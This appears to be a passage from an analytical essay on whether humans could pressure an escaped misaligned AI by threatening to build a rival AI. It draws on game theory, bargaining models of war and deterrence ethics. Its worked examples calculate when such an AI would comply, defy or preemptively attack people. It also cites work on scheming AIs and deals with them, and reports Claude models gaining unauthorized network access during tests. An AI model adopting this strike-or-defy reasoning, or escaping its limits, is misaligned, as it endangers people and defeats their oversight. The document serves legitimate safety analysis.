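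Tan's comparison between leading and following is the same as the one that decides the sign of Y, since both depend on whether a player would be better off building the system or holding back. Tan assumes that whoever holds back ends up with almost nothing, so the players race. Humans who expected giving in to leave them with almost nothing would be in the third row of the table, and they would build the rival anyway. The model doesn't give humans in the first two rows a reason to follow through on the threat.

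### When the danger is enough to stop a race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organization RAND, uses a different model and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about shared danger. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both move at the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because the risk of disaster is greater.

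A country that breaks away from mutual restraint improves its chance of coming first, from 0.5 to 1 − x, and incurs c. Breaking away doesn't pay if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2. Under mutual restraint, each country expects 60. Accelerating alone would raise that to 84 before subtracting c, the cost of disaster. If c is 10, a country gets 74 by accelerating alone, and restraint collapses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If c is 30, a country gets only 54 by accelerating alone, so neither gains by going first and mutual restraint is stable.

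Mutual racing is also stable, however large c is. With c = 30, two racing countries expect a payoff of 30 each, and one that slowed down alone would expect 6. Abraham and colleagues assume that one racing country is enough to produce the full risk of disaster. So once the other side is racing, c is the same whether a country races or slows down, and it cancels, just as D does in Tan's model.

The two models are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Tan explains the difference by saying that Abraham and colleagues study the time before a race begins, when players can still choose to cooperate, whereas Tan's players are already racing. Which model fits the threat depends on whether someone else would build an equally dangerous rival if the humans making the threat stopped. If nobody would, those humans can avoid the danger by stopping, and carrying on offers no prize to make up for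 it. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, having no prize means A equals B, so the gain from breaking away is zero and any positive c makes restraint stable. If several human groups were racing one another, each might carry on for the reason Tan gives, even though humanity as a whole would want to stop.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely doom must be for a mutual pause to be stable, by comparing building superintelligence alone with nobody building it. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a pause is stable once the probability of doom exceeds 10%. If doom is ninety-nine times as bad, 1% is enough. If doom is certain, neither side gains by building, whatever the other does. In a reply to a comment, the author adds that this result could extend to lower probabilities if the loser's AI could also cause doom.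 That is close to the situation here, where a rival could destroy humans even if the incumbent defeated it.

Shared risk can also favor cooperation, according to *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). Root models the United States and China in a series of games and finds that repeated play, the chance of a destabilizing weapon and the option of a preemptive strike all make the competition worse. But adding cumulative risks, such as misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

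In all three models, countries can hold back together and go on living much as before. The humans may no longer have that option, because with an incumbent AI loose, not building a rival wouldn't restore the world they had. If giving in to the incumbent were as bad as doom, the LessWrong post's reasoning implies that they should build a rival at any probability of doom below 100%. But the usual argument for restraint would apply again if giving in left them a tolerable life.

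Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if two racing countries created more risk than one. This matters for the threat because the rival AI would be a second danger. Suppose that in the example above the second racer caused both countries a further loss of e. A country whose opponent was already racing would gain 24 by joining in and lose e, so it would stay out if e were above 24. For humans deciding whether to respond to the incumbent by building a rival, e is large and the gain is little or nothing.

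The RAND report also models a threat to race as punishment. In the repeated version of its game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries collect smaller benefits until it does. Under a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger, both countries keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. This strategy can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and steady cooperation benefits each country more than a permanent race.

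That threat is believable in Abraham and colleagues' model because they assume that a country would rather race than hold back once its opponent is racing, so it punishes the other by doing what it already wants to do. Humans in the first two rows of the table would want to stop once the incumbent had refused. For their threat to work in the same way, the refusal would have to make them prefer building the rival, for instance by convincing them that they had nothing to gain from giving in.

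## The objection that it would provoke an attack

The incumbent AI could comply, refuse and see what the humans do, or attack the people and machines capable of producing a rival before the rival exists. The more believable the threat is, the better attacking may look to the AI.

### Why an AI might remove the people who made it

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, made the argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He asks why a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would kill people if it were completely indifferent to them. One reason is that it could use the energy and matter they depend on. Another is that people who have just built one superintelligence can build a second, which could cause the first real trouble even if humans alone stood no chance against it.

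Soares considers gentler ways for the AI to protect itself. It could make its infrastructure strong enough to survive whatever humans built next, or watch everyone closely enough to catch them building it, even as they tried to evade the monitoring. He thinks killing humans would probably be easier than either.

MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's views, comes close to describing this threat. It says that humans could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals, and that a superintelligence with an easy way to permanently eliminate all rivals would probably use it. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, make their wider case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Book Review*, a largely favorable review, summarizes why a superintelligence would not leave people alone, including that they might set off nuclear weapons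 or build another superintelligence. In the book's online supplement, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, Soares and Yudkowsky say that humans would survive only if the AI found them useful or cared about them, and they expect neither. If they are right, the AI would have nothing to weigh against the danger of leaving people alive.

On this argument, the ability to build a rival already puts humans in danger, even if they threaten nobody. An incumbent AI that hasn't attacked may be too weak, or may still need people to run power stations and chip factories. A threat gives it a reason to hurry. If the humans announce a training run, they also tell it roughly what to attack.

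A deal to stop one training run would also leave humans able to start another. The incumbent might therefore insist that they give up their chip factories as well, but then humans would have no way to punish it for breaking its own promises.

### Would it need to attack?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Soares's post that a powerful AI would gain very little by killing people. He guessed that it would get between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He also said that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it to much less than one in a billion. For scale, he put a trillionth of humanity's own resources at about $100 a year.

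Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about advanced AI, argued in the same discussion that a society of superintelligent AIs could monitor humans by assigning several AI police to each one. He said that running the police would take little energy compared with keeping the human alive. The police could also run the humans' habitat, and they would use the same secure technology as the rest of the AI society.

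If Christiano and Shulman are right, a very powerful AI could stop people from building a rival without killing them. But it would also have no reason to make concessions, because its police would find and dismantle any rival project within the hour. Their replies therefore answer the objection only by assuming an AI so strong that the threat wouldn't work on it.

Christiano made an exception for weaker AIs, which might find killing most humans the easiest way to win a conflict and might struggle to make humans harmless any other way. This exception fits the incumbent better than his main estimate does, because the incumbent has only partly escaped and humans still control much of the world's computing power. An AI in that position could have a lot to fear from a rival and no easy way to prevent one. Humans could hope to win concessions under these conditions, but they should also worry about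 an attack.

Building the rival could get people killed even if the incumbent never tried to remove them. Christiano thought the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover was war between powerful AIs. Growing a few days faster might hardly matter to an AI with no competitors, but it could decide a war, so each side would have a strong reason to seize resources that people needed. Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. In that case, a rival would have to appear very early to matter.

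### Attacking before the balance changes

Political scientists explain such attacks more generally with the bargaining model, in which power is a side's chance of winning a war. Goldstein calls a change in that chance over time a "power shift". A side whose power is declining may launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects the other side to become more dangerous later. The rising side may expect this and strike first.

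An example with invented numbers shows why the two sides may be unable to reach a deal that avoids war. Suppose humans and the incumbent AI divide a pot worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both pots, but the war destroys a fifth of each. Humans have a 70% chance of winning now, but only a 10% chance next year because the incumbent will have grown so much.

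Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.12 to the humans. Fighting next year would be worth 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so by then the incumbent would need to offer them only 0.08 to keep the peace. Even if it gave them all of this year's pot, they would end up with 1 + 0.08 = 1.08, so they do better to attack now.

Both sides could do better than this. A deal that gave humans 1.2 over the two years would leave the incumbent with 0.8, whereas war now would be worth only 0.48 to it. But the deal would require the incumbent to hand over 0.2 next year, when it could get away with handing over only 0.08, and nothing would make it keep its word.

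A smaller shift could allow a peaceful deal. If the humans' chance fell only to 50%, they could expect at least 0.4 next year, so they would accept anything above 0.72 this year, which the incumbent could offer. With these numbers, a deal is possible as long as the humans' chance next year is at least 15%.

Goldstein is mainly concerned with AI growing stronger than humanity, which makes humans the declining side. A rival AI could make the incumbent AI the declining side instead. Suppose the incumbent has a 70% chance of winning today and expects that to drop to 10% once a rival is loose. By the same arithmetic, it would attack now even if humans offered it everything they had in the meantime.

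In this case, humans can choose whether the shift happens. The incumbent could avoid the danger by complying, if it trusted them to stop building the rival and not start again later.

In one of Goldstein's historical cases, Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. The reactor was worth attacking because Iraq didn't have the weapons yet, and an unfinished rival AI would be worth attacking for the same reason. Humans could try to hide the training run, but a hidden project wouldn't put any pressure on the incumbent. If the incumbent can see the data centre, it may be able to sabotage it.

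Sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argued that rational opponents may be able to keep renegotiating if power shifts gradually. AI abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers use more computing power. A half-trained rival might pose no danger to the incumbent one week and be able to escape the next. The incumbent might not know when that would happen, so it would have reason to attack early.

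Human demands can also cause a power shift. Goldstein gives the example of an off-switch, which would weaken the AIs if humans persuaded them to accept it, making a compromise hard to find. Another example is the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel and its neighbors fought over in 1967 and that would have given whoever held it a decisive military advantage. Humans bargaining with an escaped AI would probably want it to return stolen machines, stop improving itself or accept an off-switch. Each concession would leave it less able to resist the next demand, so it might lose much more by complying than the value of the machines.

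### Attacking out of fear

In the examples so far, one side attacks because it expects to be weaker later. But two sides that both want peace may also attack because each fears the other will. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) asks whether two rational players could get into this position through a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear increases the other's. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, where Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks Schelling is about to shoot, or because he thinks Schelling expects him to.

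A simple formula, which is not Schelling's own, shows how fear can multiply. Suppose each side has a probability a of attacking for reasons of its own. Each also becomes more likely to attack as it becomes more afraid, and b measures how strongly it reacts. If p is the final probability that either one attacks, then

p = a + bp,

which gives

p = a/(1 − b).

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, the chance of attack, p, doubles from 5% to 10%. With b = 0.8, it rises to 25%. If the humans then start building a rival and this raises a by five percentage points, p rises by 25 points, to 50%. When b reaches 1, the fear keeps growing until attack is certain.

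The size of b depends on how much each side would gain by going first and how much it would lose by waiting. Goldstein notes that AIs may make decisions in nanoseconds. A human government that feared an attack by such an opponent might doubt it would have time to respond, and the incumbent would know that the government might therefore want to cut off power or bomb data centres at the first sign of trouble.

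Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that humans could stop a superintelligence only before it became one. Humans would fear AI gaining the upper hand, and the AI would expect them to try to shut it down. Both might then have a reason to strike first, although both would prefer to cooperate.

An incumbent with copies in many countries may be less likely to attack than this suggests. If it could survive anything humans did to it, it could safely wait, much as a country with nuclear missiles on submarines doesn't have to launch them at the first alarm. But a rival AI might be able to find and destroy those copies, so building one would make it riskier for the incumbent to wait.

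Other governments might attack too. A country that began a crash programme to build a rival might insist that it only wanted to put pressure on the escaped AI, but another country could see the programme as a bid for world dominance. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have fought preventive wars when they thought an opponent was about to gain a decisive advantage. They also give reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack the other's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The first of these reasons would no longer apply once a misaligned AI had escaped. Rendall and colleagues think governments would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if they saw that another country's AIs were rapidly improving themselves.

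### Comply, defy or strike

Whether pressure leads the incumbent to comply or attack depends partly on what humans ask for. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the incumbent can comply, strike at the people or machines that could build the rival, or defy the humans by doing neither. Let r be the chance that a rival gets loose if the incumbent defies the humans.

Striking is worth 0.70 to the incumbent, after allowing for the damage and the chance that the attack fails. Defiance is worth 0.80 if no rival appears and 0.20 if one does, so on average it is worth

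0.80 − 0.6r.

Humans could make a modest demand, which would leave the incumbent with 0.75 if it complied, or a harsh one, which would leave it with 0.65.

| Risk of a rival (r) | Value of defiance | Response to the modest demand | Response to the harsh demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | Defy | Defy |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | Defy | Defy |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | Comply | Defy |
| 0.15 | 0.71 | Comply | Defy |
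| 0.20 | 0.68 | Comply | Strike |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | Comply | Strike |

Under the modest demand, the incumbent complies once r passes 1/12, or about 8%, because 0.80 − 0.6r then falls below 0.75. It never attacks, because complying is always worth more. Under the harsh demand, attacking is always worth more than complying, so the incumbent defies the humans until r passes 1/6, or about 17%, and then attacks.

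Humans who had made the harsh demand might easily misread the incumbent's defiance. After raising the risk to 5%, 10% and 15% without getting compliance, they might conclude that they needed to push harder, when the next increase would provoke an attack. Pushing harder works only if the incumbent would rather comply than attack.

The incumbent's choice also depends on how much of the risk it expects to remain after it complies. Suppose it expects a quarter to remain, perhaps because other developers are working on rivals or because it doubts the humans' promise to stop. Complying with the modest demand is then worth 0.75 − 0.15r, and the incumbent complies only if r is between about 11% and 33%. Above that range it attacks, because even a quarter of the risk is too high for it to accept. If it expects half the risk to remain, complying is not its best option at any value of r.

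This gives humans another reason to keep the risk small, beyond Schelling's warning about accidents. In his model a larger risk than necessary is merely wasteful, but here it can provoke an attack from an opponent that would otherwise have complied.

Humans can also try to make striking less attractive by protecting their data centres. If this cut the value of striking from 0.70 to 0.60, the incumbent would meet even the harsh demand once r passed 25%. If the incumbent were growing stronger, striking would be worth more to it. At a value of 0.78, it would attack under either demand once r passed about 3%.

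In practice, humans wouldn't know how much the incumbent expected to gain from an attack. Suppose the value of striking is equally likely to be anything from 0.60 to 0.80, and the risk of a rival is high enough to make defiance the worst option. The modest demand then has a 25% chance of provoking an attack, and the harsh one a 75% chance.

An attack could make the threat a bad bet even if no rival ever got loose. Y compares what humans would lose from a loose rival with what they would gain from compliance. Suppose an attack by the incumbent would be as bad for them as a loose rival, and ignore every other way in which the threat could fail. If A is the chance of provoking an attack, the threat is worth making only if

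(1 − A) − AY > 0,

or

A < 1/(1 + Y).

With Y = 100, humans could accept only about a 1% chance of provoking an attack. With Y = 10 they could accept about 9%, and with Y = 0.5 about 67%. A demand with a 25% chance of provoking an attack is worth making only if Y is below 3, and one with a 75% chance only if Y is below one third.

Humans can reduce Y by asking for more, but this may not help them. The incumbent loses three times as much from the harsh demand as from the modest one, 0.15 instead of 0.05. If humans also gained three times as much from it, Y would fall to a third, but the highest Y at which the threat was worth making would fall to a ninth.

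These limits assume that the incumbent would leave humans alone if they made no threat. If Soares is right, the incumbent might attack them anyway once it was strong enough. In that case, only the extra danger created by the threat would count against making it.

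## The case for offering restraint instead of making threats

Humans could try to make peace more attractive to the incumbent AI instead of making refusal more dangerous. They might offer it computing power, legal protection or an end to work on rivals. This would give the incumbent less reason to attack a data centre, and nobody would have to start building a rival AI that could kill them.

### What a promise costs

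Schelling notes that someone who makes a threat loses something only if it fails, whereas someone whose promise works has to deliver everything he offered, even if less would have been enough. If the only favor you can offer is larger than necessary and can't be divided, he suggests offering a lottery that gives the other side a chance of receiving it.

In ordinary bargaining this asymmetry favors threats, which are free as long as they work. But when failure could mean extinction, paying for success starts to look cheap. In the earlier game, humans gain 1 if the incumbent complies, and a threat is worth (1 − P) − PπY to them, where P is the chance that it fails, π is the risk of a loose rival after a failure, and Y is how much they would lose from one. Suppose they instead promise a payment that costs them c, hand it over only after the incumbent complies, and fail just as often. The promise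 is worth

(1 − P)(1 − c),

which beats the threat if

c < PπY/(1 − P).

With the invented values Y = 100, π = 0.10 and P = 0.05, the limit is about 0.53, so humans could give up half of what they gain from compliance and still do better than by threatening. If P rises to 0.10, the threat has negative value, while a promise is worth making whenever humans give up less than they gain from compliance. But if Y is only 10 and P is 0.05, the limit falls to about 0.05, and the threat is better unless the incumbent would accept very little.

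This comparison assumes that humans can wait for the incumbent to comply before rewarding it. If they gave it computing power in advance and it cheated, they would have lost that computing power and strengthened their opponent.

### What restraint is worth

"We won't build a rival if you accept our terms" could be either a promise or a threat, depending on what humans would do without a deal. Suppose that several companies are already working on systems nobody could control, because they want the profits or fear one another. The incumbent thinks there is a 10% chance that one of these systems escapes. In the earlier example, defying the humans was worth 0.80 to the incumbent with no rival and 0.20 with one, so removing this danger would be worth 0.06 to it, more than the 0.05 it would lose by meeting the modest demand.

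A threat that created the same 10% risk could win the same concession, but humans would have to create the danger first. With an offer of restraint, they would be asking for the concession in return for removing a danger that already existed.

Humans would also give up little by offering restraint, since an uncontrolled rival AI could kill them too. But the incumbent may realize this and expect governments to stop the companies from building one anyway. It would then give nothing in return for the promise, and humans would have to offer something else.

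### Small trades instead of one large bargain

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal for peaceful bargaining. It begins with a game in which humans and a misaligned AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is anything that would permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting the AI down or retraining it.

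| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The payoffs are illustrative, but Salib and Goldstein think current law produces something like them. A company owns its AI and has a strong reason to replace a misaligned system with a better one. If the AI resisted, police and courts would side with the company. An AI that expected this would have a reason to strike first.

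This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between countries in the RAND model. Each side gets more by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or stays peaceful (5,000 instead of 3,000). So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that penalties would help, because an AI that already expects humans to destroy it has nothing more to lose. The same reasoning weakens the threat to build a rival. An incumbent that expected humans to delete it at the first opportunity might not care much that a second AI could destroy it too.

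They also doubt that restraint alone would work. Suppose the law forbade humans to delete the AI but let them keep it working mostly for them. In one version of the game, the AI gets 1,500 from obeying and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to a war worth 1,000, and humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone. But if a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans couldn't give the AI the 1,000 it needed and still keep more than 3,000. The AI might also distrust the arrangement, because its gains from the protection would come out of the humans' share, and humans could later take them back.

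A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other wouldn't solve this problem, since the losing side might have no court left to sue in. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harmed them. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. An attack might be worth 5,000, but it ends the trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it would have gained by attacking.

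That calculation ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number of trades required. But discounting could also make attacking better however many trades are possible. If there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that the whole relationship breaks down, the expected value of trading forever is only 3/0.001 = 3,000, so attacking is better. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the chance of a breakdown has to be below 0.06% per trade. Frequent trades would help, because less could go wrong between one and the next.

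Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side will attack if it expects the other to. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to the incumbent, it should trade if it thinks the chance that humans will do the same is more than one in six. If trade is worth only 5,001, it has to be 99.9% sure that they will. Humans who announced that they were building a rival would look like attackers, which could make the incumbent give up on trade. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting rights early, before AIs become dangerous, partly to show that humans intend to cooperate.

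Humans also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who pays an accountant $300 to do her taxes. She could do them herself in half an hour, half the time the accountant takes, but she would lose $500 of legal work. Similarly, an AI that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better itself. But if it was short of energy, which people also need to live, it might prefer to take their power supply and let them die.

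### If the AI grows stronger

Any of these deals could fail later. An AI might trade peacefully while it accumulated money and hardware, then attack once it had nothing left to gain or fear from people. By waiting, humans would have lost whatever chance they had of winning earlier.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger and limit their argument to AIs of moderate power. They would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AIs improving their own abilities without human oversight. A court might be able to enforce these duties against an AI that kept its money in a bank, but an incumbent with hidden copies in several countries could ignore the court. They also want humans to remain able to harm the AI in a war, for example with an off-switch that works only some of the time, so the AI would still have something to fear under their peaceful arrangement.

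Rewards and punishments can also support each other. An AI with property has something for a court to take away, so giving it rights makes smaller penalties possible. Rewards likewise reduce the risk that Schelling's fractional threats need to carry. In the example with X = 9, the incumbent complies only if defiance carries more than a 10% risk of a loose rival. If humans also offer a reward worth half of what the incumbent would gain from successful defiance, the risk only has to exceed 5%. Humans have to provide the reward when the incumbent complies, but they face half the risk if it defies them.

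### Deals with AIs that are still weak

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes deals with AIs that haven't escaped. A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. The proposal concentrates on schemers with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either themselves or through a successor. A suitable AI would also have to be able to keep a deal, trust humans a little, and want things that humans could provide using few resources.

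The company would donate money to a foundation that represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security holes it knew about. Most of the money would stay in escrow until humans had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word.

An AI like this has poor alternatives to negotiating with humans. It probably can't take over, and its developers will soon replace it. It could help a more powerful successor take over, but the successor might have different goals and no interest in repaying the favor. It could try to give the successor its own goals, but it would have to do this in secret, and its developers failed to align an AI even while working openly. Humans already exist, though, and can negotiate with it now.

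For an early schemer, the next model is already a rival AI, so developers don't need to threaten to build one. They can offer the schemer a share in a future where humans remain in control, which may be more than it would get from its successor.

The incumbent is in a much stronger position. Suppose an AI cares about resources in direct proportion to how much it gets, and would receive nothing if it tried to take over and failed. A deal is attractive only if

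share offered × chance that humans pay > chance of taking over.

An early schemer with a 1% chance of taking over would accept any promised share above 4%, even if it thought there was only a 25% chance that humans would deliver it. An incumbent with a 70% chance of winning would want more than 87.5% of everything if it thought humans were 80% likely to deliver. If it thought they were only 50% likely to, even an offer of everything wouldn't be enough.

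Redwood Research accepts that powerful AIs of this kind would probably ignore an offer. But some AIs might be nearly as happy with a little as with everything, and humans might be able to make deals with those AIs even if the AIs had a substantial chance of taking over. Humans could also make deals with weaker AIs for help against the incumbent. A model still inside the company might know the incumbent's security weaknesses or the signals its copies use to recognize one another.

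It isn't clear that current AIs respond to payment as these plans require. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters. In some versions, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and they paid the $4,000. But the money had no more effect than letting it take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. Claude 3 Opus is an old model with no power to seize anything, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an escaped AI would bargain.

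Trust is another obstacle, because researchers often lie to AIs in safety tests and a developer has an obvious reason to invent a deal that tricks a model into confessing. Transformer also points out that paying AIs for evidence of past scheming might encourage them to scheme and save the evidence. Paying the incumbent could create a worse incentive, because other AIs might learn that they can get an offer by escaping.

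### How much could humans get?

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a startup that makes training environments for AI models, was more optimistic in online exchanges in 2025 and 2026. He argued that a misaligned AI would probably negotiate with humans because both sides would lose by fighting. He saw no good reason to expect the usual obstacles to a deal: uncertainty about each other's strength, commitment problems and disputes over things that can't be divided. He put the chance that misaligned AI would directly cause human extinction at around 5%, assuming that transformative AI arrives this century. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* adds that economic models of war don't generally predict fighting just because two sides want different things.

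Barnett may be right about indivisible goods, since an AI and humans could presumably share land, energy and computing power. The commitment problem is harder to dismiss, because an AI that keeps getting stronger will lose less and less by breaking its word.

Even if there is a deal, it may be a bad one for humans. The incumbent has no selfish reason to give them more than it expects to lose by getting rid of them. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of everything. It can then expect to get 0.999 × 0.99 ≈ 98.9% of everything by fighting, so it will concede at most about 1.1%.

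Barnett thought people might live well on a very small share. That could be true in a vastly larger economy, but it isn't today. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, the world's 8.2 billion people would fill more than 4% of its land, not counting farmland. Farming takes up about a third of all land. The AI could promise people a comfortable share of future growth, but they would have to survive until that growth came, and the early years of expansion might be when the AI was least willing to spare the resources.

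To get more, humans would have to make war worse for the AI. They could threaten to destroy things it wanted, though even nuclear weapons might not do enough damage if it had spread widely. A rival AI could do much more damage. In the same example, if a war came with a 10% chance that a rival would take everything, the incumbent's payoff from fighting would fall to 0.89 and it might concede up to 11%. If humans can't harm a strong AI, their offers may therefore gain them very little, unless they can offer something it can't take by force.

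### People who never agreed

There is also a moral objection to the threat, because a few officials or company directors would be gambling with the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. In the worked example, a 5% chance of failure followed by a 10% risk of a loose rival gave a one in 200 chance of catastrophe. If the rival would kill everyone, that risk is equivalent to about 40 million deaths on average.

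Self-defense doesn't obviously justify threatening to build an unaligned rival. Farrell argues in *Justification of Deterrent Violence* that some deterrent violence is justified on the same grounds as self-defense, because a wrongdoer who forces someone to choose between harming him and being harmed should bear the harm himself. That might justify harming the incumbent AI, if an AI can be a wrongdoer, but a rival would also harm people who had done nothing wrong.

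Moral philosophers discussed a similar problem in nuclear deterrence. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, since spies would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity. Kavka asks whether the country may still intend to retaliate when it knows that retaliating would be wrong.

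Kavka argues that deterrence can be an exception to the Wrongful Intentions Principle, his name for the common view that it is wrong to intend to do something you know to be wrong. An intention normally matters because it leads to an act. But an intention to retaliate can change an enemy's behavior, and if it deters the enemy, the retaliation never happens. Forming the intention may therefore be right even though acting on it would be wrong.

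Another paradox is that a rational and morally good person can't form the intention, because he sees that he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. A further paradox is that he would have to corrupt himself to do what is right, perhaps by going through a program that made him value revenge over innocent lives. He could instead hand control to someone who already wanted revenge. In the AI case, decent leaders might have to give the rival project to people who would actually finish it.

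Another philosopher, David Gauthier, thought that if it was rational to adopt such an intention, it was also rational to carry it out. In *Devil's Bargains*, David Lewis sided with Kavka. On Kavka and Lewis's view, humans could be right to threaten to build a rival but wrong to build it after the incumbent refused.

Kavka's defense of deterrence has conditions that this threat may not meet. The intention to carry out the threat must be very likely to deter, the threatened harm must be no greater than the harm it prevents, or at least roughly similar, and the risk of having to carry out the threat must be small. Humans who knew little about the incumbent's goals could hardly be confident that the threat would work. If they were risking extinction for slightly better terms, the threatened harm would also be too large.

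Leaving the outcome to chance changes the moral problem. Kavka distinguishes between risking an accidental killing, as when a driver speeds to the hospital with a sick passenger, and risking that you will later kill on purpose, as when a gentle young man joins a violent gang. Humans who start a dangerous training run but hope to stop it are more like the driver. They don't have to intend to release the rival, so the Wrongful Intentions Principle is less of a problem. But their threat endangers bystanders as soon as the run starts, even if the threat succeeds, whereas Kavka's country harms nobody if its enemy is deterred.

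One reply is that the bystanders are already in danger and never agreed to that either. Suppose the incumbent has a 20% chance of killing everyone if humans do nothing. A threat that cut this to 10% but added a 2% chance of death from a rival would reduce each person's risk to 12%. Everyone would have a selfish reason to accept the gamble, even though nobody had asked them. This reply doesn't work if the incumbent would have let people live after they gave in, because some or all of them might then die in an attempt to get better terms.

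## Can a race to build AI raise the danger in small steps and then stop?

In the calculations so far, humans could set the chance of a rival AI getting loose at 5% or 10%, hold it there while the incumbent AI decided, and remove it once the AI complied. They could do this with Schelling's black box, but they might not be able to with a race to build AI. Brinkmanship works only if the danger rises gradually, both sides see it rising, and it falls when the threatened side gives way.

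### Safe below sixty

Schelling's driver can't threaten the armed hitchhiker with a small risk of a crash if the car is safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty. No speed gives a 5% chance of a crash, so he can only threaten certain death, and the hitchhiker doesn't believe that threat.

The driver could raise the danger in small steps if neither of them knew the speed at which the car would skid, though this variation is not Schelling's. Suppose both think it will skid at some whole-number speed from 51 to 70, each equally likely. Going from 50 to 51 then carries a 1 in 20 chance of a crash. If the car is still on the road at 60, ten speeds are left, and going to 61 carries a 1 in 10 chance. If it reaches 68, going to 69 carries a 1 in 2 chance.

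Accelerating a car is a worse tool than the black box, which is equally dangerous every day. A driver who has reached 55 is safe while he stays at 55, so he has to keep accelerating to keep up the pressure, and each step is riskier than the last. The hitchhiker may also know the car better than the driver does. If the hitchhiker is sure it will hold the road up to 68, lower speeds won't scare him. An incumbent AI might likewise be better than humans at judging when a new model could escape.

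Brinkmanship requires the probability of disaster to rise gradually, but the disaster itself can be all or nothing, like nuclear war or a rival AI's escape. If escape depended on a single ability, humans might give the AI that ability in one step, without warning. If escape also depended on ordinary mistakes, the danger would be spread over many steps.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, so they didn't have to be clever enough to break out. Schelling's threat relies on this kind of accident, and a hurried race would probably produce more of them.

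### Does the danger grow smoothly?

The best evidence for smooth growth comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which largely involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about 4.5% a week. If the danger of a loose rival grew at the same rate, a risk of 1% would take a year to reach 10%, and humans would have plenty of small steps to choose from.

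But the danger might not rise in step with the time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to see how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on how long the task takes a human. Difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so a small improvement can raise a model's time horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

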